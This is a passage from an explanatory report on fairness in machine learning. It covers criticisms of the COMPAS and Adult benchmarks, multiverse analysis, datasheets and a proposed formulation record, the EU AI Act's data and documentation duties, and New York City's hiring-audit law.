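Suppose that 20% of the people in each group commit one more violent offense, and that police make arrests at the rates in this study. The records would show re-arrest for 0.56 × 20% = 11.2% of White people and 0.42 × 20% = 8.4% of Black people. A model that learned these rates would underestimate the risk for both groups, and more so for Black people. For drug offenses, the bias would probably be in the opposite direction. The usual COMPAS target counts any new criminal offense that led to a jail booking, so it may combine errors in both directions. Nobody can work out the net effect from the dataset alone.

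### The argument over shared benchmarks

A benchmark is a dataset on which many researchers test their methods to compare results. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should stop using COMPAS and other criminal-justice data as general-purpose benchmarks. Error rates that are equal in the data may be unequal in reality, as in the example of the city's incomplete records.

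Researchers who treat the file as a generic table can also misread it. Some papers treat a prediction of high risk as the outcome a defendant would want, only because the file codes it as 1. Others treat being granted bail as a good outcome, although many defendants cannot afford to pay it. The tool's follow-up period includes arrests after a defendant's case has closed, when a decision about release before trial no longer matters.

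Better predictions might not lead to fairer decisions, because judges can ignore the scores and may do so more often for Black defendants. Bao and colleagues add that anyone who improves a risk tool takes a position on criminal justice, since some reformers want to end cash bail or jail far fewer people instead of predicting risk more accurately. They recommend a well-designed simulation for researchers who only want to demonstrate a method.

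One defense of shared datasets is that they let researchers compare a new method with an old one. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts these criticisms of COMPAS but still uses the dataset, because it improves on a method that earlier researchers had tested on it. It presents the results only as a technical comparison. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes the standard datasets for a similar reason, but adds tasks from Folktables because the standard datasets have known faults. Fabris and colleagues point out that public data also have an advantage over simulations, because readers can see that nobody invented the data to suit the method.

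Another defense of reuse is that sensitive data are hard to get. Bao and colleagues say that it can take years to build the relationships needed to obtain criminal-justice records, and that agencies often restrict sharing. European data protection law bans the use of information about religion or health, with exceptions. But researchers who rely on public data can study only the groups recorded in it. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 36 datasets and found none with information on religion. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no paper they reviewed had used that information to test for unfairness.

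Researchers use the shared data in different ways, which weakens the argument from comparability. Of 69 papers that used COMPAS, 59 gave enough information to show how race was handled, and Simson and colleagues found eight approaches among them. In 53 of the 59, the researchers reduced the data to two racial groups, either by dropping everyone else or by combining several groups into one. Only one paper kept all six racial categories.

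Simson and colleagues measured the effect of such choices using a dataset of marketing calls by a Portuguese bank, which nine papers had prepared in seven different ways. They trained 13 models on each version, ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness, and compared the rankings across versions. A rank correlation of 1 means that the models are in the same order on two versions, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.75 for predictive performance but only 0.04 for fairness. Some disagreement about fairness is expected, because some papers compared age groups while others compared occupations or marital status. Even so, readers need more than the name of the dataset to compare one paper's results with another's.

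Some comparisons rely on information that the dataset does not contain. German Credit, another common benchmark, describes people who borrowed from a bank in the 1970s. It uses one code for both single men and women who were married, divorced or separated. Ten of 22 papers nevertheless claimed to have extracted the borrowers' sex.

### Which datasets researchers use now

Fabris and colleagues reviewed 558 fairness papers from 2014 to June 2021 and identified 226 datasets. Adult appeared in 118 papers, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35, while more than 100 datasets appeared only once. Simson and colleagues looked more closely at 142 papers from the same period that used tabular data, and then at papers from two conferences in 2023.

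| Dataset | Share of uses up to 2021 | Share of uses in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30.0% | 20.3% |
| COMPAS | 24.6% | 12.5% |
| German Credit | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| Folktables | Not yet available | 15.6% |

The later figures come from only 64 uses and a wider range of research, so they are weak evidence of how much the use of each older dataset declined. They do show that researchers adopted Folktables quickly. But Adult and Folktables together made up 36% of uses in 2023, so the field still relied heavily on American census surveys.

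Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias Begins with Data* that fairness studies still commonly focus on the old benchmarks Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. In *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) reviewed 95 software engineering studies, using a search updated in September 2025. They found that this research was growing but remained largely academic, with little industry collaboration, which may help explain why researchers still depend on public data.

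Papers differ in how they reuse datasets. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) uses the rebuilt version of Adult, along with Folktables data that allow several income thresholds. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) states that its benchmarks, including COMPAS, need no further cleaning, six years after Barenstein reported the error in ProPublica's file. All six tasks in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) come from Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses Adult and COMPAS for its main experiments and two other datasets in an appendix.

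Researchers now have less reason to rely on two or three datasets. Along with *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson and colleagues released software that downloads and prepares 44 datasets in a consistent way. They used it to compare seven methods for reducing unfairness across 136 combinations of dataset and protected group, and no method was consistently best. The methods often changed the scores by no more than 0.01. This is good evidence that success on the Adult dataset does not show that a method works in general, although nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States.

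### Running every combination of choices

Researchers can also find out how much a result depends on how they prepared a single dataset. In *multiverse analysis*, a method from psychology, the analyst lists the choices they have to make and the reasonable options for each, runs the analysis with every combination, and reports the whole range of results instead of one number. For example, four ways of grouping ages, two ways of handling missing values and three cut-offs would give 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 analyses.

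Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied this method to the Folktables task of predicting which people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance. They varied nine choices in building the model, including the type of model, whether it could use race or sex, whether to drop small racial groups from the training data, and how to divide the data for training and testing. The options gave 61,440 combinations.

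To score each model, they calculated the gaps between racial groups in true positive rates and in false positive rates, and took the larger gap. A score of 0 means both rates are equal across groups, and 1 is the worst possible score. The scores covered the entire range from 0 to 1 and had little relation to predictive performance, so many models that performed about equally well differed greatly in measured fairness.

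The researchers also estimated how much of the variation came from each choice. The method of dividing the data accounted for 37.5%, and its interaction with the final cut-off for another 31.3%. The division of the data, which few teams would think of as a decision about fairness, mattered far more in this study than the type of model.

In a second experiment, Simson and colleagues kept each model fixed and changed only how they evaluated it. They grouped people by race in one of two ways, kept or dropped small groups, and used either the full test data or one of six subsets, such as residents of San Francisco, which gave 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 evaluations per model. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 under the original evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. Someone could make that model look fair without changing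 its predictions, which the researchers call fairness hacking.

These figures probably overstate how much careful analysts would disagree, because the researchers included some options that they strongly discourage, such as leaving small groups out of the evaluation. If a team always tested on everyone, only two of the 28 evaluations would remain, one comparing White people with everyone else and one comparing all the racial groups separately.

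Very small groups can also produce extreme scores by chance. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data. If the test data contained only two insured people from such a group, the group's true positive rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Combining the groups avoids this problem but can hide poor treatment of one of them. A team could report separate results with each group's size and a margin of error, so that readers can tell a large disparity from a poorly measured one.

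Running 61,440 models takes a lot of computation, but running a random 1% of the combinations, about 600 models, showed which choices mattered most almost as well as running all of them. As when comparing targets, a team should decide which options are defensible before it sees any results.

Simson and colleagues kept the target variable fixed. A team could vary it along with the processing choices, as Ding and colleagues varied the income threshold. The spread of results would then show how much a conclusion about fairness depends on the question as well as on the processing. It would not reveal an error that every version shares. For example, thousands of analyses of COMPAS would not show who committed a crime without being caught.

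### A checklist for reuse

A team that wants to reuse a dataset can ask five questions before it trains a model. Some newer datasets come with a datasheet (a standard description, covered in the next section) that may answer several of these questions. For older datasets, the team may have to trace the original source or contact the people who collected the data.

| Question | Adult | COMPAS data |
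|---|---|---|
| Who collected the data? | The Census Bureau; Kohavi and Becker selected the records | ProPublica, from public agencies' records |
| What did they want to find out? | How many Americans had jobs; later, how well algorithms could predict | Whether one risk tool treated Black and White defendants differently |
| Who or what is missing? | People outside the American workforce of 1994 | Defendants outside one Florida county, and crimes that led to no arrest |
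| Who set the threshold? | Kohavi and Becker chose $50,000 | ProPublica chose two years |
| Which questions can the data not answer? | Who would repay a loan or do a job well | Who reoffended without being caught, or what people in jail would have done if released |

If the team's question belongs in the last row, more careful processing will not help, and the team needs other data or a different question. For instance, a lender could use Adult to check that its software equalizes selection rates. To learn whether equalizing them would turn away reliable borrowers, the lender would need records of who repaid their loans.

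## Documenting how the data and the question were fitted together

Ding and colleagues had to find the source of the Adult dataset by trial and error because its documentation did not name the census file. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard documents that would spare later users this kind of work. Most describe a finished dataset or model and leave out much of how a team arrived at its question.

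### What goes into a datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. It proposes that the creators of a dataset write a similar document, answering questions about the dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing and labeling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Later users can then judge whether the data suit their task. The datasheet is also meant to make the creators think harder, so the paper advises them to read every question before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans.

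Several of the questions bear directly on problem formulation.

| Question for the creators | A case where the answer matters |
|---|---|
| For what purpose did you create the dataset, and did you have a specific task in mind? | The Census Bureau ran the survey behind Adult to study employment |
| Is it a sample of a larger set, and does it represent that set? | The celiac project had test results only for patients who already seemed ill |
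| Does each record have a label or target? | ProPublica's label shows new arrests, not new crimes |
| What information is missing from individual records, and why? | Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved |
| Did you observe the data directly, get them from people's reports, or infer them, and how did you check them? | CarCorp's suppliers attached approximate credit-score ranges |
| Did you keep the raw data? | Adult's public file has the $50,000 threshold but not the incomes |
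| Could the way you collected or labeled the data lead to unfair treatment in later uses? | Medical spending reflects unequal access to care |
| For which tasks should nobody use the dataset? | Adult cannot show who would repay a loan |

Gebru and colleagues refined the questions for about a year and tested them with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip questions about law and ethics when these were in a separate section, so the researchers spread these questions across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones, which people could answer without making a legal judgment.

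A datasheet does not demonstrate construct validity, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge, but it may contain enough information to show that validity is lacking. A datasheet for the hospital's insurance claims could describe every cost correctly. Readers might notice that claims cover only the care patients received and conclude that cost is a poor measure of need. But they would already have to be thinking about need, because the datasheet describes the data, not the decision to use them to choose patients.

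### Model cards, data cards and a diary

A *model card* is a similar document for a trained model. It summarizes the model's intended use, evaluation, performance and limitations, according to *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026). *Data cards* are like datasheets but shorter. The template in *Data Cards* (2022) has a section on motivations and use, where producers explain why they made the dataset and list the suitable and unsuitable uses they know of.

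Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, wanted teams to document their work as they went along. They objected to the justifications that people sometimes make up afterwards for datasets they built hastily or because the data happened to be at hand. Borrowing from software engineering, they proposed five documents:

- a requirements specification, which explains who needs the data and for what;
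- a design document, which explains whether existing datasets would do, how the team will turn its requirements into measurements, and what trade-offs and assumptions it is making;
- an implementation diary, which records how the team carried out the design, why it did things that way, and what it had not foreseen;
- a testing report, which assesses whether the dataset meets its requirements and is safe to use;
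- a maintenance plan, which sets out how the team will find and fix errors and outdated data.

Each document has named roles, such as an owner, a reviewer or an adversarial tester. Hutchinson and colleagues draw the process as a cycle, because a team may need to redefine its problem when its assumptions fail or its goals change.

### One purpose, stated once

Suppose CarCorp had written a datasheet for its leads and a model card for Alex's classifier. The datasheet would have listed the data's purpose as supplying car dealers with customers, and the model card would have listed the model's intended use as predicting whether an applicant's credit score was above 500. Both statements would be true, but readers would still not learn that the team had first wanted to predict dealers' decisions and gave up because it had too few decisions in its data.

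Some forms encourage a single answer. The data card template lists possible purposes for a dataset, such as research or production, and instructs producers to select one. *AI Data Development* (2025) scores datasheets, giving one point for a clearly stated purpose, zero for a vague one and minus one for a missing one. CarCorp could have earned the point by clearly stating its last formulation, but an honest account of all three successive formulations might have looked vague.

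Datasheets can record the reasons for a choice and the options that were rejected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using them to explain, for example, why a team filled in missing values with the most common value instead of deleting the incomplete records. But that is a choice about processing data, and teams have not made a habit of explaining their choice of target in the same way. This is understandable, since the creators of a dataset often do not know what others will later predict with it, and the writers of a model card mostly want to tell users what the model does now.

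Hutchinson and colleagues come closest to recording how a question changed. Their design document covers trade-offs and their diary covers surprises, but they designed both for teams that build a dataset to meet a set of requirements. CarCorp's team, like most of the data scientists Guerdan and colleagues interviewed, started with existing records and changed its requirements to fit them. If such a team decides it does not need a new dataset, it may never start the diary.

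### A formulation record

A *formulation record* would fill this gap. The version below is a synthesis of ideas from the literature. It is not an established standard, and no study has tested it. A team would start the record before training a model and add a dated entry whenever it considered a new target. It would contain:

- the goal, in the words of the people who will use the system;
- each target the team considered, and the data that made it possible or impossible;
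- who decided, what they rejected, and why;
- which results, including results by group, the team had already seen when it decided;
- known differences between groups in how completely or accurately the records capture the outcome;
- the event that would make the team reopen the choice.

As measurement theorists recommend, the team can compare each new target with the users' own words, which stay fixed. The entry about earlier results would help readers spot performance bias. The entry on group differences in recording has a precedent in *Datasheets for Healthcare AI* (2025), whose form requires creators to state the demographic distributions in their data and explain how these may introduce bias. The reopening event resembles an item in a maintenance plan, but it applies to the question as well as the data.

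Most of a short record for the car-finance project can be filled in from the account by Passi and Barocas.

**Goal:** to "improve the quality of our leads" so that dealers keep buying them (Brian, project manager).

| Target considered | Relevant data | Who decided | Outcome and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a particular dealer would finance the lead | Close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers' decisions | Data scientists judged the data insufficient | Set aside; they advised the business team to collect more decisions |
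| The lead's credit-score range | Ranges for about 100,000 leads, a tenth of the total | The business team suggested it; approval not known | Simplified, because suppliers' ranges overlapped |
| Whether the score is above 500 | The same ranges, many of them 476–525; free tax data did not help | Business analysts suggested it, citing market research | Project halted about August 2017, after poor results near 500 and a decision in or after June not to buy Experian's data |

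**Results already seen:** credit-score ranges had improved predictions of financeability when the analysts used them as a feature. No results by group are known.

As far as is known, the team did not examine whether recording differed between groups. They could have checked whether applicants with a recorded range resembled the nine-tenths without one, and whether credit scores were equally precise for different groups.

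**Reopen if:** enough dealers agree to share their decisions, or a supplier offers exact scores with applicants' consent.

The last two entries show what the team at CarCorp could have written, though nobody there is known to have written them. A manager who joined the company a year later could see from this record that the team had dropped its first target because it lacked data, not because the target was a bad idea. If dealers then began to share their decisions, the manager would know to return to that target. An auditor could also see from the record that the group comparison was missing.

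### How completely people fill in the existing forms

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public repositories (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and UCI). They noted whether each dataset's download page contained particular pieces of information, most of them based on the datasheet questions.

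| Information on the page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have already used the data | 95% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
| Why the creators made the dataset | 57% |
| How they collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labeled the data | 39% |
| Other ways they could have done so | 2% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Possible effects on the people in the data | 0% |

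The 2% figure for other ways of preparing the data is the closest available measure of how often creators record options they did not take. It covers alternative ways of labeling, sampling and cleaning, so the figure for labels alone cannot be higher. Some of the missing information may be in research papers, because Rondina and colleagues looked only at the download pages. But they chose popular datasets, which tend to be better documented than others.

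*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) covered all 7,433 dataset cards then on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or creators may more carefully document datasets they expect people to use.

The 86.0% looks much better than the figures from Rondina and colleagues, but a section can contain text and still lack the important facts. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 Hugging Face dataset cards in more detail. Ten of the 19 subsections were empty in at least 57% of the cards, and only 18% documented who the data came from.

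More recent data on model cards show a similar pattern. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 model cards from Hugging Face. More than 90% of them covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 60% mentioned uses outside the model's scope. Developers seem more willing to document technical details than limits on use.

The form a repository provides makes a large difference to what dataset creators document. In the study by Rondina and colleagues, 92% of Hugging Face pages and all UCI pages linked to papers or systems that used the data, and both repositories had a field for such links. Kaggle and OpenML had no such field, and none of their pages included the links. Repositories could therefore probably get more creators to mention rejected labels by adding a field for them, although this would not ensure good answers.

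A formal standard may eventually settle which fields documentation should include. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) draws on a proposed "Zero Draft" of such a standard, dated September 2025, with separate templates for datasets and models.

### Does documentation change decisions?

Some evidence suggests that a well-organized document helps its readers. In evaluations reported in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, people extracted information faster and did better work with cards describing an AI system's purpose, benefits and risks than with continuous text. A reader who finds the target variable quickly is more likely to question it, but the evaluations did not test whether readers went on to reject unsuitable systems.

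Evidence about the people who write the documents is less encouraging. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a qualitative study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. Gebru and colleagues similarly saw their product teams avoid ethical questions that were grouped together. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites research showing that the documents often have no clear purpose and that organizations often offer no incentive to write them.

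None of these studies measured whether writing a document led a team to choose a better target. Guo and colleagues' experiment suggests that it could, but their students saw relevance scores while they were still choosing. A document that a team fills in just before release, after training its model, would affect the choice much less. A direct test would assign some teams at random to keep a formulation record from the start, then ask experts to rate all the teams' final targets without telling them which teams had kept a record.

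### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this documentation for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.

Article 10 deals with the data used for training, validation and testing. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, providers must have suitable practices for managing:

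- their design choices;
- how they collected the data and where the data came from, including the original purpose of collection if the data are personal;
- their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent";
- whether the datasets they need are available, sufficient and suitable;
- possible biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination;
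- gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and ways to fill them.

The duty to formulate assumptions about measurement comes close to a duty to document the gap between construct and target. A care-management provider would have to state its assumption that spending measured health need, which others could then challenge. If CarCorp's system had been high-risk under European law, the duty on suitability would have applied to its missing dealer decisions.

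The provider must also write technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists its contents, which include the system's intended purpose, "what the system is designed to optimise for", and the key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions behind them. The provider must explain why its performance metrics are appropriate, describe how it obtained and labeled the training data, and record relevant changes to the system over its lifecycle. Annex IV refers to "datasheets" for describing the data.

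These duties go further than most voluntary forms, but do not clearly require a formulation record. A regulator could read "key design choices including the rationale" as covering rejected targets, though the text does not mention them. The duty to describe trade-offs concerns technical solutions for complying with the Act. The duty to describe changes to the system might not cover changes a team made to the question before it had a system. The Act requires test reports to be dated and signed, but does not require this for the choice of what to optimize.

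The Act also relies heavily on the provider's own description of the intended purpose. According to an introductory passage of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, datasets "including the labels" should be relevant, and as complete and free of errors as possible, in view of that purpose. Cost labels in a care-management model are therefore open to challenge if the provider describes the purpose as finding patients with the greatest health needs, but nearly perfect if it describes the purpose as predicting cost. UnitedHealth used almost the second description to defend Impact Pro. An authority that could see the users' original goal could better tell whether the provider had narrowed the purpose to suit the data.

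None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies to assess compliance. Under the original law, all the rules would have applied by August 2, 2027. The high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The delay covers the sections of the Act that contain Article 10 and the documentation duty in Article 11, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

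The same amendments let small and medium-sized companies, and those somewhat larger, give the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission must produce. They also allow more organizations to use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission. Organizations must show that other data would not work, protect the sensitive data, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Teams often need such data to find out whether their records are less accurate for one group.

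### Data bias profiles

The Act requires providers to look for bias but does not specify how to measure it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a *data bias profile* to a dataset's documentation. The profile consists of three numbers, each comparing an advantaged group a with a disadvantaged group b.

*Representation difference* is the share of records from group a minus the share from group b. The Adult data they used are 68% men and 32% women, so the difference is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.

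*Separation difference* is meant to detect label bias, meaning labels that are wrongly negative more often for group b. A model is trained on the data and scores everyone, and the analyst compares how well the scores separate positive from negative labels. One part of the measure, W, is the area under the curve (AU-ROC) within group a minus the same area within group b. The other part, C, compares people across the groups:

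C = P(a positive from a outranks a negative from b) − P(a positive from b outranks a negative from a).

The separation difference is (W + C) / 2. If the areas within the groups are 0.85 and 0.75, and the two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.70, it is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15.

The third number measures how easily a model can guess group membership from the other features, using the area under the curve of a model trained to do so. For sex in Adult it is 0.93, so a model could still guess sex well if the sex column were deleted.

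To find out which problems matter most, Ceccon and colleagues damaged the training data on purpose and tested the resulting models on undamaged data. They either removed people in the disadvantaged group or changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. The table shows the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, for four of their eight comparisons.

| Dataset and groups | Original data | Whole group removed | 20% of its positive labels changed | All its positive labels changed |
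|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Folktables employment data, by race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| COMPAS, by race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

In the Adult dataset, changing a fifth of women's positive labels widened the gap as much as removing all women from the training data. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group made no statistically significant difference in any of the eight comparisons. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have worried too much about under-represented groups in training data and too little about faulty labels. They stress that this does not justify neglecting inclusion, and recommend using scarce data on disadvantaged groups to test models. They also advise teams to look for several possible target variables and compare them.

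Label bias did the most damage in datasets whose features clearly revealed group membership, such as Adult and the X-rays. In Folktables and COMPAS, where the features revealed less, a model could less easily learn to give low scores to only one group. But the COMPAS results rest on the assumption that the original labels are right. Ceccon and colleagues call their test data "unbiased" only because they did not alter it, and the COMPAS data still records arrests instead of crimes.

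The profile has the same weakness, since an analyst calculates it from the recorded labels. In the earlier example of the city with incomplete records, the separation difference would be zero because the model reproduced those records perfectly for both groups. The representation difference would also be zero, because the groups were the same size. An analyst could not tell from either number that the model missed people in need.

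A high separation difference does not prove that the labels are faulty either, because the outcome may be harder to predict for one group. Ceccon and colleagues accept that the numbers may not distinguish biased data from real differences between groups. They give no thresholds for acceptable bias, and describe the profile as a prototype that others should develop. In a formulation record, the numbers could help a team decide where to look for recording errors, but the team would still need evidence from outside the dataset.

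### Four objections to keeping a record

Gebru and colleagues accept that a datasheet always takes some extra effort, and think that teams will write one only if it fits into how they already work. The person who writes it may also get little from it, since it mainly benefits later users. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that careful work on datasets is often an unpaid addition to people's jobs and earns them little credit.

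A formulation record can be much shorter than a datasheet. The one for CarCorp has three targets, and the team could have written each entry in a few minutes after the meeting where it made the decision. Reconstructing the history later takes far more work, as Ding and colleagues found with Adult. A language model could draft entries from meeting notes, but Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because the creators would lose the chance to reflect. That concern is stronger here, since analysts who work with coding agents tend to repeat the agent's reasons as their own. A reasonable compromise would be to let the model collect dates and figures while the people who made the choice write the reasons. A team with a low-stakes project could keep an even shorter record.

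The second objection is that people will fill in the record only because they have to. The dataset cards with complete sections and empty subsections suggest that many would. Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, which helps a little. A reviewer who can send the record back would probably help more, especially one who also checks it against the team's code and data. The form should require specifics such as "few dealers reported decisions" instead of "data limitations". But it should not require a minimum number of rejected targets, because a team that considered only one would have to invent the others.

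Companies may also fear giving away trade secrets. Gebru and colleagues warn that datasheets could accidentally reveal proprietary information, and a list of failed targets could save a competitor months of work. The final target may not be a secret anyway, as with Impact Pro. A company can reduce the risk by keeping the full record private and publishing a summary of the goal, the final target, the people it covers and any known differences in recording. Similarly, the AI Act's technical documentation is for national authorities and the bodies that assess compliance. But patients, job applicants and outside researchers then see less, and have to trust whoever reads the full version.

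The hardest objection to answer is that the documentation could be used against the company in a lawsuit. In an American disparate-impact case, a record that the company considered and rejected a less discriminatory alternative could be the plaintiff's best evidence. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the team to write nothing down.

This advice protects the company less than it seems to. A plaintiff may still learn of the alternative from employees' testimony, emails or old code, and the company would then have no record of why it rejected it. If the team rejected a target because it predicted the outcome badly or could not be measured, a dated entry is better evidence of this than an explanation written after the lawsuit began. The entry would also help show that the company had searched for alternatives, which Black and colleagues want the law to require. Teams can follow Gebru and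 colleagues in recording facts, such as each group's selection rate, without offering legal conclusions about them.

The record would still harm a company that rejected a fairer target for a poor reason. That benefits the public, but it also gives such companies a reason not to keep a record, so voluntary records will tend to come from the teams with the least to hide. A legal duty to keep records could correct this by applying to everyone, and lawmakers could encourage honest entries by counting a dated record in a company's favor. Neither Article 10 nor Annex IV offers that protection.

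## Auditing the choice of problem as well as the model

An *output audit* compares a model's decisions or errors across groups. To compare selection rates, an auditor needs only the decisions and each person's group. To compare error rates, the auditor also needs labels, and treats them as correct. Neither comparison shows whether the model should have been predicting something else. A *formulation audit* also addresses that question, by examining whether the target variable, the data and the population suit the stated goal.

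New York City makes employers publish output audits of their hiring tools, so outsiders can see what such audits contain.

### What New York City's hiring law requires

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars employers in the city from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), describe it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The auditor works out a selection rate for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two, and then calculates

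impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group.

In the invented hiring example, the model selected 50% of group a and 20% of group b, so group b's impact ratio is 0.4, half the four-fifths threshold. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish this figure and keep using the tool. A different city agency would handle any discrimination case.

For tools that give scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio is 0.33. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median unrealistic because employers set their own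 cut-offs.

A tool that scored applicants at random would do very well in such an audit, because every group would have nearly the same selection rate. The law does not require the auditor to check whether high scorers are good at the job, or to find out whether the vendor trained the tool on sales, managers' ratings or recruiters' past choices. The closest requirement is that employers give candidates a notice identifying the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026), but nobody has to test whether the tool really assesses them.

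### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116 in 44 reports published up to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

Readers can learn little about an employer from many of the results it published. The law lets an auditor pool records from several employers and several kinds of job, and 62% of the audits did not identify the job. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include some of the same results. When there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data, which in one audit were scores from a random-number generator.

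Missing information about applicants was a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the auditors left them out of the ratios. Let s be the number of people selected from a group, n the number of applicants known to belong to it, and x the number whose group is unknown. If all x belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

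Suppose an employer selected 45 of 100 known members of a group, and the most selected group has a rate of 50%, so the published ratio is 0.9. If there are 50 more applicants whose group is unknown, the true ratio could be as low as 0.6 or as high as 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure was 28%.

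Employers could narrow the range by also publishing the selection rate among people who did not state their group. If the employer in the example selected 25 of these 50 people, the lowest possible ratio rises to 0.72 (if only the 25 rejected people belong to the group) and the highest falls to 1.12 (if only the 25 selected people do).

### Compliance and enforcement

The same researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The rest are not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell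 whether a missing audit is a violation.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department had not received many complaints and was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The state comptroller's audit that December gave a reason to discount the low number of complaints: 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. DLA Piper reports that the department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. The department can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation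 per day.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. In 2026 the department gained more staff, a research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them, though most of the initiatives it describes concern prices and subscriptions. It is not yet clear whether cases under the hiring law will follow. Stricter enforcement would produce more impact ratios and more accurate ones, but it would not lead anyone to examine the target, because the law does not require that.

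### How much an auditor can learn from outputs

An outside auditor often has to send cases to a finished system and see what comes back. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, studied how many cases this takes. In their method, a regulator sets a tolerance δ for the gap between two groups. The auditor checks one person at a time and updates

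Λ = log (highest likelihood of the results if the gap exceeds δ / highest likelihood if it does not).

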